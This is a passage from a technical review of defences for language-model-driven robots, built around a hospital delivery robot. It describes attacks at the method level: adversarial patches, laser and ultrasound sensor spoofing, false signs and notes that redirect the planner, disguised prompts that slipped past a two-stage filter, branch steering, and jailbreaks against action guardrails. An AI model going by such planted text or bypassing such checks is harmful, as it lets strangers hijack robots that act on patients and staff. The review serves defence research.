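Zhang and colleagues report an error rate of 2.7% for their main sensor, which would still produce a false alarm about every 1.2 seconds in a camera that takes 30 frames per second. They suggest taking a majority vote over several frames. They also calculate that an attack would have almost no chance of escaping detection for 30 frames in a row, but this assumes that the results for each frame are independent. An attack weak enough to escape detection in one frame will probably escape it in the next.

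Most commercial sensors don't let users read the covered pixels, so Zhang and colleagues taped over ordinary pixels instead. They ran all their tests at close range. They argue that distance doesn't matter, because any signal strong enough to spoil the picture should also disturb the covered pixels. That is plausible, and in their tests the covered pixels registered some signals too weak to leave obvious stripes.

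However, the detector could help against at most two of the six camera attacks in *Phantom Menace*. It would miss lasers and projectors because the cover keeps out their light, and it would miss ultrasound because that misleads the image stabiliser without changing the pixels' charge.

### Do the camera and the joints agree?

A robot can also check one sensor against another. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a vehicle whose satellite positions imply a different speed from the one its wheel sensors measure. If the hospital robot's reported position jumps 200 metres while its wheels roll two metres, at least one reading is wrong. The comparison doesn't show which one, or whether the cause is an attack or a fault.

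Extra sensors don't help much unless software compares their readings. The physical robot arm tested in *Phantom Menace* had two cameras and still failed nearly all its tasks under camera attacks.

In November 2026, Wang, Xu and Li proposed a defence for robot arms in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*. It compares visual input with proprioception, the arm's own measurements of its joint positions, which a printed patch cannot falsify. They noticed that patches that work across many tasks tend to disturb how a VLA represents the robot itself. Some patches produce features like those of a second robot arm, and others suppress the features of the real one.

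The method works in three steps:

1. Software uses the joint positions, the arm's known shape and the camera's position to calculate where the gripper and wrist should appear in the picture.
2. It examines the model's image features to find where the model "sees" a robot. Each small square k of the picture gets a weight w_k according to how much its features resemble a robot rather than background. The weights add up to 1.
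3. It measures how far the two locations are apart:

D = √(Σ w_k · d_k²)

Here d_k is the distance from square k to the nearest square where the arm should be. If all the weight falls on the real arm, D is zero. If a fifth of the weight falls on a patch ten squares away, D is √(0.2 × 100), or about 4.5.

When D exceeds a threshold, the software hides the most suspicious squares from the image encoder and recalculates D. It repeats this until D is low enough or it has hidden the maximum number of squares. The researchers set the threshold using harmless random patches, so the method doesn't need examples of attacks.

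In the LIBERO simulator, the detector caught 97.8% of attacked images for OpenVLA and 93.8% for π0, and it wrongly flagged 1.7% and 0.9% of clean images, respectively. The table shows task success rates, averaged over the four task sets.

| Model | Attack | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | None | 68% | 68% |
| OpenVLA | Universal patch from *When Robots Obey the Patch* | 0% | 63% |
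| OpenVLA | Added image of a second robot arm | 4% | 60% |
| π0 | None | 92% | 92% |
| π0 | Patch that suppresses the real arm's features | 21% | 89% |
| π0 | Added image of a second robot arm | 45% | 83% |

False alarms did little harm, because the robot responds to one by ignoring part of the picture instead of stopping. The second arm looks natural, and when it appeared in OpenVLA's images, four of the five image-only detectors tested did hardly better than chance.

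Controlling a real robot arm, OpenVLA put a toy duck in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials without a patch, 5 of 20 with one, and 16 of 20 with both the patch and the defence. The detector caught the patch in all 20 defended trials. These results are encouraging, but the trials covered only one task and one type of patch.

Wang and colleagues also tested two adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. The first aimed to cause errors without changing the model's features for the robot. The second used full knowledge of the detector to try to keep D low. Making either attack harder to detect also weakened it, until it did about as much damage as random noise.

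These results are good evidence that this kind of patch can't easily evade this detector. They are weaker evidence about adaptive attacks in general, because both adaptive attacks were variants of one older method, tested on one model and one set of simulated tasks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a patch made for a particular task could mislead the model about the target object without affecting how it sees the arm. The detector could miss such a patch, although the attacker would need to know more about the task to make one.

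The method also requires a camera that can see the robot. A delivery robot's camera may point down the corridor and never show the robot's own body, so the hospital would have to rely on other comparisons, such as checking wheel movement against satellite position.

According to Wang and colleagues, *CertVLA* (2026) defends against patches by repeatedly covering parts of the picture and checking whether the model's actions stay consistent. It provides certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee against a defined class of attack, which doesn't depend on guessing what an attacker will try. But the model has to run several times for each decision, which causes a delay. This matters because Wu and colleagues found that the longer a patch has affected an arm, the less likely the arm is to recover.

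### Training models on damaged pictures

Adversarial training changes the model rather than the sensor. Lu and colleagues retrained their four VLAs on a dataset in which 30% of the data contained one of the six camera attacks, at random strengths. The retrained model needs no extra equipment on the robot and no extra computation while the robot is working.

The table shows OpenVLA's average success rate on the four simulated task sets, with the attacks at medium strength.

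| Attack | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 73.7% |
| Laser blinding | 52.5% | 70.4% |
| Light projection | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Laser colour strips | 24.4% | 68.2% |
| Electromagnetic colour strips | 42.6% | 61.6% |
| Electromagnetic truncation | 4.2% | 15.6% |
| Ultrasound blur | 0.1% | 44.4% |

The largest gain was on the Object tasks, where success under ultrasound blur rose from 0% to 66.6%. Success under light projection barely improved. It rose from 26.4% to 28.4% on the Goal tasks and fell from 14.0% to 11.8% on the Long tasks, so Lu and colleagues are wrong to say that performance improved in every case. Projection may be harder to defend against because a projected image can look like part of the scene, whereas stripes and blur have a regular form that a model can learn to ignore.

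Lu and colleagues report that the defence lowers performance on clean tasks by about 3%. That fits OpenVLA, but the average drop across all four models was only 1.4 percentage points. The largest drop was for π0 on the Long tasks, from 85.2% to 77.4%.

The paper describes the retrained models as robust to disturbances outside their training data. The experiment doesn't show this, because it tested the models on the same six attacks used in training. A fairer test would train them on five attacks and test them on the sixth. The training also didn't include voice attacks, so there is no reason to expect the retrained OpenVLA-OFT to resist the false command that stopped it before. The defence helped least against light projection, which did some of the worst damage on the real arm and might be the attack the hospital most needs to stop.

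Yin and Zhang designed a more specific form of training for patches. It uses two copies of OpenVLA: a fixed "teacher" that receives clean pictures, and a "student" that receives the same pictures with a patch added. Training adjusts the student's image encoder until its attention falls on the same places as the teacher's and moves between them in the same way. This addresses the problem they had identified, that a patch draws attention away from the gripper and the target.

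| OpenVLA in the simulator | No patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.2% failed | 100% failed |
| Earlier patch training | 26.5% failed | 96.6% failed |
| Yin and Zhang's training | 23.3% failed | 25.9% failed |

The researchers recomputed the patches against each defended model with full access to its image encoder, which is a much stronger test than reusing old patches. When they left out the part of the training that matches attention, the failure rate under attack rose to 87.5%. The defended model still failed 51.4% of the Long tasks under attack, but it failed 46.3% of them with no patch, so the attack did not cause most of those failures.

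On the real arm, the training raised the success rate under attack from 23.0% to 67.4%, close to the original model's 71.6% without a patch. The defended model wasn't tested on the real arm without a patch, so it is unknown whether the training lowers the arm's success rate when there is no attack. Yin and Zhang applied the defence only to OpenVLA, and they leave open whether it would resist patches that imitate objects named in the robot's instructions. They also note that no training can recover information about an object that the camera can't see.

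### Is the reading fresh?

None of these methods is designed to detect when an attacker replays a genuine signal recorded earlier. To detect a replay, the robot can make an unpredictable change and check whether the next reading reflects it.

Active sensors such as LiDAR, which send out energy and measure what returns, can do this directly. In the challenge-and-response method of Shoukry and colleagues, the sensor switches itself off at random moments. It emits

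B(t) = u(t) · A(t)

where A(t) is its normal signal and u(t) is randomly 1 or 0. When u is 0, nothing should come back. If the sensor still receives a signal, something else is transmitting. An attacker can notice the silence and stop too, but no equipment can stop instantly, and the method looks for what arrives during the delay.

Because the sensor's own signal also takes time to fade, the method subtracts a prediction ŷ from the measured signal y and averages the squared difference over the T measurements in the silent period:

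g = (1/T) · Σ (y − ŷ)²

It raises an alarm when g exceeds a threshold. Shoukry and colleagues demonstrated this on magnetic wheel-speed sensors and radio tag readers, not on LiDAR.

The method works only if the sensor detects the leftover signal before the attacker's equipment stops transmitting. Shin, Son and colleagues (2016) bypassed this kind of timing check in *Sampling Race* and concluded that no effective, general defence for active sensors existed at the time. The newer LiDARs that put a pattern in their pulses use a similar idea, but Sato and colleagues' adapted attack could still hide a pedestrian from one at longer distances.

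A camera or satellite receiver emits no signal that could be switched off, but the robot can move instead. In 2009, Mo and Sinopoli proposed adding a small random signal, called a watermark, to a control system's commands. In *TRUST Security Seminar*, Sinopoli compares the attack this addresses to intruders playing old security video while they break in. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020) recounts how the Stuxnet malware did something similar at a uranium enrichment plant in Iran, sending harmful commands to the centrifuges and replacing the true measurements with recorded ones.

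With a watermark, the command the robot carries out is

u = u* + Δu

where u* is the command it would normally use and Δu is the random addition. Software that knows Δu predicts the next sensor reading, ŷ, and compares it with the actual reading, y:

g = average of (y − ŷ)² / σ²

Here σ² is the usual variance of the prediction error, so g is normally about 1. The software raises an alarm if g is well above 1.

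Without a watermark, a recording of a steadily running system can look just like a live reading. *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) proves that the test then raises an alarm during a replay no more often than it raises false alarms. With a watermark, the recording contains the old random signal instead of the current one. In a simplified system where each reading responds only to the latest random change, the expected value during a replay is

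g = 1 + 2m²/σ²

where m is the typical size of the watermark's effect on the reading.

Suppose the hospital robot adds random movements of about one centimetre. If its LiDAR is normally accurate to two centimetres, a replay raises g to 1.5, which the software could detect after enough readings. If its satellite position is accurate only to one metre, a replay raises g to 1.0002, which would be almost impossible to detect. Larger movements would make replays easier to detect, but they would also shake the samples.

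Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014), in *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems*, treat this trade-off between detection and control performance as the central design problem. Adding the watermark only some of the time can reduce the loss of control performance. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019), in *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, show how a system can learn a good watermark while it runs, even when its parameters aren't known in advance.

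The watermark has to stay secret, because an attacker who can read the robot's commands could include the expected response in a false reading. Most of the evidence comes from mathematical proofs and simulations of conventional control systems, and there seems to be no published test on a robot controlled by a VLA.

A robot could test for a replayed voice order by asking the speaker to repeat a random word, which an old recording wouldn't contain. Synthetic speech might still pass this test. Moving the robot wouldn't expose a replay, because the speaker's words don't depend on how the robot moves.

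### Why does a sign get through?

When someone tapes a false instruction beside the lift, the hospital robot's sensors are working properly. No stray energy reaches the covered pixels. A second camera would show the same sign, and position readings from the joints or wheels would match the picture. The image is also current, so if the robot moves a centimetre, the sign shifts in the picture as it should.

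Shoukry and colleagues explicitly assume that the object the sensor measures can be trusted, partly because they consider it impractical to alter a robot's surroundings without revealing the attack. That is reasonable for a radar that measures distance, but less so for a camera connected to a model that can read, because an attacker can add text to the scene with only paper and tape.

Some of these defences stop patches, even though patches also leave the camera's picture accurate. The defences work because a patch makes the model process the picture abnormally, for example by drawing its attention away from the gripper or by producing the features of a robot where there is none. A false sign works without any such malfunction, because the model reads its text correctly, as it would read a genuine notice that the lift is out of order. Hiding all text from the model would stop the false sign,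 but it would also hide the genuine notice.

Better sensing could make an attacker's signs more effective. Heavy blur made signs much less effective in Ling and colleagues' tests, so a camera that corrects blur would protect the robot from ultrasound attacks but also make those signs easier to read.

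## Which defences limit what text can command?

A false sign beside the lift passes every check on the hospital robot's sensors, so a defence has to deal with the text after the robot has read it. Software can reject text that looks malicious. It can also check where the text came from and prevent that source from changing the task, however reasonable the wording.

A content filter has little to go on when text is polite and plausible. *AuthGuard-R* describes a hospital robot ordered to take a medicine package to one nurses' station. On the way, its camera picks up a printed notice saying that the station has closed and that packages should go to another. The notice could be genuine, malicious or out of date, and its wording would be the same in each case. Under a rule about sources, the robot doesn't need to know which it is, because a notice on a wall has no authority to change a destination.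 In their survey of embodied agents, Liu and colleagues likewise argue that a robot must decide whether information is "authorized to alter control flow", meaning the steps it carries out.

### Warnings, second checks and masking

Samarakoon and colleagues tried three simple defences against the 20 notes in their basket test. The first warned the model in its prompt to ignore written instructions in the scene. The second gave the same model the picture, the user's command and the proposed plan in a fresh conversation, and had it correct the plan if it didn't follow the command. The third, masking, used text-recognition software to find the text in the picture and cover it with a plain colour before the model received the picture.

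The table shows the attack success rate, measured on the written plans.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Warning in the prompt | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Second check | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Masking all text | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Masking stopped all 5,400 attacks, but it would interfere with many robots' work more than the test suggests, because sorting plastic fruit into coloured baskets requires no reading. If masking covered every word a hospital robot saw, the robot couldn't tell one patient's samples from another's or find a room by its number. Samarakoon and colleagues name shelf labels, packaging and medication labels as cases where masking could get in the way. The hospital could avoid part of this problem by using barcodes that hold only an ID number, which ordinary software can look up without giving the model any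 text to interpret.

Masking also depends on finding the text. The notes in this test were printed and always lay in the same place, so the result doesn't show how well masking would work in a cluttered corridor.

The warning is less restrictive because it covers only instructions and still lets the model read labels. It is also less reliable, since GPT-4o still followed two of the notes every time when the user spelled out the whole sorting rule. Those 60 trials were about half of the roughly 120 attacks that got past the warning.

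Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that the warning helped Gemini more because Gemini already tended to reject notes explicitly, while GPT-4o tended to overlook them. Three models are too few to test this explanation, and the warning cut Qwen's rate to 0% even though Qwen also overlooked most notes.

The model that performs the second check receives the same picture, including the attacker's note, so the note can mislead it too. Developers could probably remove this weakness by giving the model only the command and the plan. It could still detect that the user had asked for the blue basket and that the plan used the red one.

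### Can a filter recognise an attack?

Selective masking is meant to hide malicious instructions while leaving useful text readable. In their smart-glasses study, Li and colleagues used a small language model to score each piece of text in a picture from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be a malicious instruction, and software blurred anything that scored above 0.7. In three tasks, the filter cut the rate at which Qwen3-VL-235B followed the attacker's text from 100% to between 12% and 15%. For GPT-4o, the success rate of false safety information fell from 62% to 12%.

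These results count only successful attacks, so they don't show how many genuine signs the filter blurred. The filter also scores text by its content, so a calm, false notice about a closed nurses' station might get a low score.

Dorzhiev built a two-stage filter for the simulated robot in RIPA. The first stage uses fixed rules to block any message that mentions both delivery zones and to send any other message with a known attack phrase or format to a separate language model, which labels it safe or malicious. Messages that break no rule go straight to the robot's model.

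The filter cut the average success rate of attacks using known patterns from 83.5% to 0%. Dorzhiev then wrote 19 disguised attacks and tried each 30 times. Of these 570 attempts, 58 (10.2%) passed the filter and redirected the robot.

That percentage understates the danger from an attacker who has found a text that works. All 58 successes came from two of the 19 texts, one of which worked 30 times out of 30 and the other 28 times out of 30. Three more texts passed the filter but didn't redirect the robot. In every successful attack, the fixed rules found nothing suspicious, so the second model never examined the message. Sending every message to that model would close this gap, but it would slow the robot down and rely on another model that text can mislead.

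The filter blocked none of 20 harmless commands, but even if those commands were typical, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 14%. Each command also named only one zone. An ordinary hospital order, such as taking samples from a ward to the laboratory, names two places, and a rule like RIPA's might block it.

Disguised attacks are a problem for defences in general. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with adaptive attacks designed for each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two of the defences resemble a warning in the prompt. One uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted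 text. Success rates against these two were as low as 1% with a standard set of attacks, but rose above 95% for both when an automated search was used to find better wording.

In a contest with more than 500 participants, people also found 265 successful attacks against the markers and 178 against the repeated request.

None of these tests involved a robot, and Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker plenty of computing power. A visitor with a sheet of paper gets few attempts in a hospital corridor, but could practise on the same commercial model at home. Samarakoon and colleagues used the same 20 notes with and without their defences, and left optimised notes to future work. Their low percentages are therefore good evidence that the defences work against a careless attacker, but only weak evidence that they would work against a persistent one.

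### Which source may set the goal?

A source rule requires provenance and privilege separation, which gives each source only the powers it needs. The table applies AuthGuard-R's rules to the hospital robot.

| Source | Can it set the goal? | Can it supply a fact? |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse logged in to the hospital system | Yes | Yes |
| Supervisor | Can approve risky or exceptional jobs | Yes |
| The robot's position and obstacle software | No | Yes, about position and obstacles |
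| Sign read by the camera | No | Only as an unconfirmed report |
| Speech in the corridor | No | Only as an unconfirmed report |
| Retrieved document | Not unless someone authenticates it | Only as an unconfirmed report |
| The robot's own model | No | No, it can only propose actions |

The powers apply to each field of the order separately. In AuthGuard-R's notation, simplified here,

AllowedSrc(destination) = {operator, supervisor}

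AllowedSrc(obstacle ahead) = {trusted sensor}

A single trust score for the whole prompt wouldn't work, because one prompt can contain a nurse's order, a stranger's sign and the model's own notes.

The robot would handle the notice about the closed station like this:

1. The nurse asks for a delivery. Software turns the request into a form with fields for the robot, package, destination and deadline, and asks about anything unclear. "Bring it to the office" isn't enough until the nurse says which office.
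2. The nurse confirms the form, and the system adds a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Changing the form afterwards would make the signature invalid. The form also has an expiry time and a number that the robot accepts only once, so an attacker can't replay an old order.
3. The camera reads the notice, and software labels the text "camera".
4. The model reads everything and proposes going to the other station.
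5. A conventional program finds that the new destination came from the camera, which has no power over that field, and rejects the change.
6. The robot stops and asks for help. If the station really has closed, the nurse signs a new order.

Step 5 has to take place outside the language model, because a label inside the prompt may not stop the model from obeying the labelled text. Ye and colleagues tested role tags and found that models tend to infer a text's role from its style.

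The rule protects the robot's goal better than the facts it relies on, because a provenance label records where information entered the system, not whether it is true. A false notice that the lift is broken doesn't change the destination, so the robot may accept it as a report and take a longer route. The drone in the CHAI tests is a harder case, because the false claim on the sign determined which roof it chose. A hospital can require a room number in every order, but a drone operator in an emergency may not know which roofs are clear, and so may be unable to name one.

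Signing orders also doesn't stop an attacker who is able to sign them. AuthGuard-R leaves out malicious employees and stolen keys, and requiring a supervisor's approval for risky jobs would limit only some of the damage. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, only two of 61 defence records cover memory and retrieved documents, and five cover the meaning of things in the scene, so there is little evidence about how well such rules work on robots.

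### Why isn't the microphone a trusted source?

If the hospital lets microphone input set the robot's goal so that nurses can give spoken orders, anyone who can get a signal into the microphone gains a nurse's authority. An inaudible command, speech carried by a laser, a recording and a visitor's voice would all correctly get the label "microphone", because the label identifies the sensor and not the speaker.

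Some systems keep even less information. In RIPA, software puts camera text and transcribed speech on the same internal channel, so the model receives both in the same form. Dorzhiev's threat model includes a person who speaks a command near the robot.

Recognising the nurse's voice would stop some strangers but not a recording of the nurse. AuthGuard-R treats nearby speech as untrusted by default. The hospital could still let nurses give spoken commands if the robot waited for the nurse to confirm each one on a screen or with a badge. This would take longer and require a free hand. The hospital might also let the robot obey "stop" without confirmation, since anyone who sees an accident coming should be able to halt it, but then anyone could also use the word to disrupt deliveries.

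Authentication between the robot's components has a similar limit. Dorzhiev points out that the robot's middleware has optional security features that would prevent an attacker from publishing false LiDAR distances. But if an attacker used a laser to make the LiDAR itself measure false distances, authentication would accept them because they came from the genuine component.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

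Under AuthGuard-R's rules, the planning model still reads the attacker's text. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025 for software agents, keeps the text from reaching the planner at all. It builds on an earlier proposal by Willison to separate the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted content. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a successor that adds formal rules for checking plans in advance, explains how the original works. Applied to the hospital robot, the steps would be:

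1. A planning model receives only the nurse's order. It writes a short program: go to the lift, find out whether it is working, take it if so, and otherwise use the ramp.
2. A separate reading model examines the camera picture when the program needs an answer. It can't issue commands, and the program accepts only a yes or a no.
3. A conventional program called an interpreter runs the plan. It tags each answer with its source and with who may read it.
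4. Before each action, a fixed policy uses the tags to allow or refuse it.

A sign that gives another destination would reach only the reading model, and the program never takes a destination from that model. Some programs do, so the tags are necessary. If the plan were to look up the ward in a document and go there, an attacker could change the destination by editing the document, without changing the plan.

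CaMeL doesn't alter the language models. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that the defence can therefore protect a system whose owner has no access to the models' internals. That would suit a hospital that buys its robot's model from another company.

The main drawback is reduced flexibility, because the planner has to anticipate what the robot might find. On AgentDojo, a test for software agents with clearly defined tools, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss of usefulness as comparatively modest. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters.

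The loss is larger when an agent has to act on what it sees. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Their situation is closer to a robot's, since one click can change everything they see next. The planner never sees the screen, so it has to write instructions in advance for many possible situations. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four on AgentDojo, and about half the steps were fallbacks that never ran.

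The protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of the strongest unprotected models, although some smaller models improved by up to 19%. The researchers also report scores that count a task as solved if any of several independent attempts succeeds, but a robot that has dropped a tray of samples may not get another attempt.

An attacker can also mislead the reading model into choosing the wrong branch of a legitimate plan, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. The attacker can't add a new action, but may be able to choose among those already in the plan. If the hospital robot's plan includes the ramp as an alternative, a false "out of order" notice can send the robot there. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the picture with the web page's underlying code and asking a second, independent model to verify the reading, but they also built attacks that exposed the limits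 of both checks.

Policies over the tags don't easily solve this for screens. A command to send an email has a clear meaning that a policy can check, while a click at a certain point could log in or delete a file. Robots probably have the same problem, because "move the gripper two centimetres left" is much harder to check than "deliver to the laboratory". A VLA has no obvious place for the separation, because one network both reads the picture and chooses the movement.

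Other designs avoid writing the whole plan in advance. Fides, which Foerster and colleagues also adapted, lets the planner choose one action at a time but hides the content that tools return. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes two systems that use an extra language model during the task. Progent uses it to update the security rules, and DRIFT uses it to check whether the next action fits the plan. Both systems are more flexible, but their security again depends partly on a language model's judgement.

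### Isolating robots from one another

In the simulated kitchen, one model received all the robots' observations together, and a false warning in Alice's observations led Bob to do what the attacker wanted. Nagaraja and colleagues tried calling the model separately for each robot, with only that robot's observations.

| Only Alice's observations altered | One shared call | Separate calls |
|---|---|---|
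| Runs in which Bob did the attacker's work | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Share of the attacker's actions completed | 90% | 50% |
| Attacker's actions by Alice, average per run | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| Bob's actions on the real task, average per run | 14.4 | 20.4 |

If isolation made no difference, all three of Bob's bad runs would fall in the shared group by chance about one time in 12. A test with three robots makes the result more convincing, because separate calls kept both of Alice's teammates out of the attack in all five runs.

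Isolation didn't protect Alice, who still read the false warning and now did all the attacker's work. When the researchers altered both robots' observations, Bob joined in every time, even with separate calls. The robots also still shared a memory. A false claim passed through it once led Bob to carry out the attack, but 11 other texts, each tried once, failed. Nagaraja and colleagues suggest separating the memories too, but they didn't test this, and it would make it harder for the robots to cooperate. They also suggest ending a robot's session as soon as it finishes its job, because Bob complied with the attack only after finishing his.

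*Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes a similar gap between software agents. Even if each agent has its own protected planner, a planner may trust a message from another agent, including any attack text in it. Robots that exchange messages would therefore need to pass on the source label with the text. Otherwise, if one robot forwarded the text of a stranger's sign, the second robot could mistake it for a request from the first.

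### What if a stranger's sign is legitimate?

Burbano and colleagues, who developed CHAI, object that authentication works only where developers can list the trusted people in advance, as in a household. On a public street or in a disaster zone, a robot may need to obey someone it has never encountered. Their example is flaggers, who use signs to direct traffic around roadworks and have already confused some self-driving cars. A car that ignored every unauthenticated sign could drive into the roadworks.

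The objection is much weaker inside a hospital, because the hospital can give its staff accounts. Even there, a visitor may have good reason to warn the robot about a wet floor.

One defence is to let unknown people make a robot more cautious but never give it a new goal. Anyone could then stop or slow the hospital robot, but only staff could change its destination. This limits the harm but makes disruption easy. It also doesn't fully solve the flagger's case, because a flagger may direct a car into the oncoming lane, which would normally be the opposite of cautious.

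Another defence is to check the text against an independent record. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026), a software agent stopped work after reading a document with a false notice that put the work on hold. When a label showed that the notice came from an unverified source, the agent checked the official record and carried on. On another task, the agent dismissed the same notice even though it had no label, so these examples don't show how often labels help. A car could check a sign against an up-to-date list of planned roadworks, if one existed, but there would probably be no such record after an earthquake.

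Burbano and colleagues propose that a robot should judge whether an instruction is appropriate given the robot's surroundings, physical state and mission. It could then follow a flagger's directions but refuse an instruction to drive off a cliff. But signs have already misled the kind of model that would make this judgement, in one case even after the model had recognised the risk of a collision.

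## What can be checked just before the robot moves?

However an attack gets into a robot, it must change what the robot does to cause physical harm. A check between the model and the motors can therefore work without recognising a false sign, a patch or a planted document. If the hospital robot's next command would drive it down a staircase, the check can block the command regardless of why the model issued it.

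Most defence research includes this stage. Of the 61 defence records in the survey by Liu and colleagues, 46 cover the action interface, where a plan becomes commands that the robot can execute, and 22 cover task planning, another common stage. A record can count under several stages. Liu and colleagues point out that for a VLA that writes no plan, the action may be the only place where software can enforce a rule.

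### Limits in a separate controller

The simplest checks use fixed limits. A controller separate from the model can restrict the robot's speed, the force of its arm and the area it may enter. For robots that work beside people, the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 lists limits on the force, pressure and energy of contact with a human body, as Feng and colleagues explain.

*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes two designs. In runtime shielding, a filter checks each proposed action and changes it only as much as needed to keep it within the limits. It might slow the hospital robot near a patient, for example. In runtime assurance, a simpler, verified controller takes over whenever safety is at risk. This controller could be a program that only brakes.

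These controllers also have to be fast. A robot moving at speed v needs a stopping distance of

d = v·τ + v² / (2b)

where τ is the delay before it brakes and b is how quickly it loses speed. At one metre per second, with b at one metre per second squared and a delay of 0.1 seconds, the robot needs 0.6 metres.

A language model would take much longer to decide. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) measured a median of 4.4 seconds per command for GPT-4o-mini and 1.26 seconds for a small model running locally. With those delays, the same robot would need 4.9 metres to stop with GPT-4o-mini and about 1.8 metres with the local model. The paper concludes that conventional software on the robot should enforce urgent limits.

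### Rules in temporal logic

Fixed limits can't easily cover rules that depend on the situation, such as keeping out of whichever room is hazardous today. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, proposed RoboGuard, which writes such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for what must happen always, eventually or in a certain order. One rule is

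G(!goto(region_1))

G means "always" and the exclamation mark means "not", so the robot must never go to region 1. RoboGuard works in four steps:

1. The robot's designers write general rules in ordinary language. The main tests used three: respect privacy, don't harm anyone and avoid hazardous areas.
2. While the robot works, a language model uses these rules and the robot's current map of places, objects and people to write specific rules in temporal logic. This model never receives the user's request, so a malicious request can't influence it directly.
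3. Conventional software translates the planner's proposed steps into the same notation and checks them in order.
4. If the plan satisfies the rules, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the software substitutes a plan that does.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that step 4 always produces a plan that satisfies the rules from step 2, but those rules may be wrong. For example, the language model may fail to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon.

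In simulation, the jailbreak method RoboPAIR produced unsafe plans in 92.3% of attempts without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. When the attacker could also see RoboGuard's map and rules, the rate rose to 5.2%. RoboGuard allowed all the harmless tasks. On a real wheeled robot, all 35 harmful requests worked without RoboGuard and none worked with it.

The 5.2% is encouraging, but each adaptive attack used only 15 queries to language models, so a more persistent attacker might succeed more often. The quality of the rules also mattered. When the rule-writing model had to answer without reasoning step by step, the attack success rate in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

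### A harder test, and a second model

RoboGuard did much worse in an independent test. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, gave simulated household robots 300 harmful and 300 harmless tasks, using five jailbreak methods for the harmful ones. With GPT-4o as the planner, RoboGuard halved harmful outcomes, from 47.7% to 23.9%, compared with a cut of about 97% in the original simulation.

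The table shows results for five checks on plans or actions, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner. The checking times come from the GPT-4o tests.

| Check | Intervened in harmful tasks | Intervened in harmless tasks | Harmful outcomes | Checking time per harmless task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 41.9% | – |
| AgentSpec: fixed rules for each action | 20.1% | 3.7% | 31.6% | 0.00 s |
| RoboGuard: temporal logic | 7.3% | 3.3% | 23.7% | 7.59 s |
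| Llama Guard 3 Vision: a second model reads the plan | 51.7% | 18.4% | 20.2% | Under 1 s |
| EMBGuard: a second model reads the plan | 59.7% | 26.8% | 18.2% | Under 1 s |
| RoboSafe: model-written rules for each action | 77.5% | 74.9% | 15.1% | 22.81 s |

RoboSafe had the fewest harmful outcomes but hardly distinguished harmful tasks from harmless ones. With GPT-4o, it intervened in 92.8% of harmful tasks and 91.0% of harmless ones. Stopping a random three-quarters of all tasks would have reduced harm about as much as RoboSafe did with DeepSeek.

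RoboGuard's figures are hard to reconcile. It intervened in 7.3% of harmful tasks, yet harmful outcomes fell by 18 percentage points. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to its ability to make the robot replan, but the robot should replan only after an intervention. The study may have counted some tasks with replanning as having no intervention.

The difference in tasks probably also contributed to the weaker result. The original tests mostly concerned where a robot went and whom it might hurt, while the household tasks included risks of fire, electric shock and poisoning, which are harder to express as rules about places.

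A second model can review a plan without anyone writing a rule for every danger. Liu and colleagues describe this as a separation of powers, in which one model proposes an action and another component allows it. But the reviewer may share the planner's weaknesses if both use the same type of model.

Giving the reviewer more information can also make it miss more harmful tasks. When Llama Guard received the robot's camera image as well as GPT-4o's plan, the share it missed rose from 44% to 66%, while its false alarm rate fell from 22% to 12%. The image may therefore have made the reviewer less likely to object to plans in general, rather than worse at telling harmful plans from safe ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that pictures of an ordinary home made the plans look safer.

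### Monitors that keep checking

A runtime monitor keeps checking after the robot has started. Gong and colleagues divide such monitors into those that diagnose a failure, prevent an unsafe action or help the robot recover. AgentSpec and RoboSafe check each action just before the robot performs it, so they can use newer information than a check on the original plan. But by then the robot may already have carried out part of a harmful plan.

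A monitor that examines each action separately can also miss errors that build up. If an attack pushes the hospital robot one centimetre sideways for every metre it drives, each movement may look normal, but after 50 metres the robot is half a metre off course. To catch this, the monitor also has to compare the whole route with the plan.

Liu and colleagues suggest combining fast and slow checks. Conventional software would enforce distance and speed limits in every control cycle, while a language or vision model would review the situation less often, or when something unusual happened.

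### A safe delivery to the wrong person

A plan can pass every safety check and still be wrong. Suppose a false notice leads the hospital robot to deliver medicine to the wrong nurse. It drives slowly, avoids everyone and enters no hazardous area. *AuthGuard-R* calls this "safety-compliant mission hijacking" and defines it, in simplified form, as

H = X · S · (1 − A)

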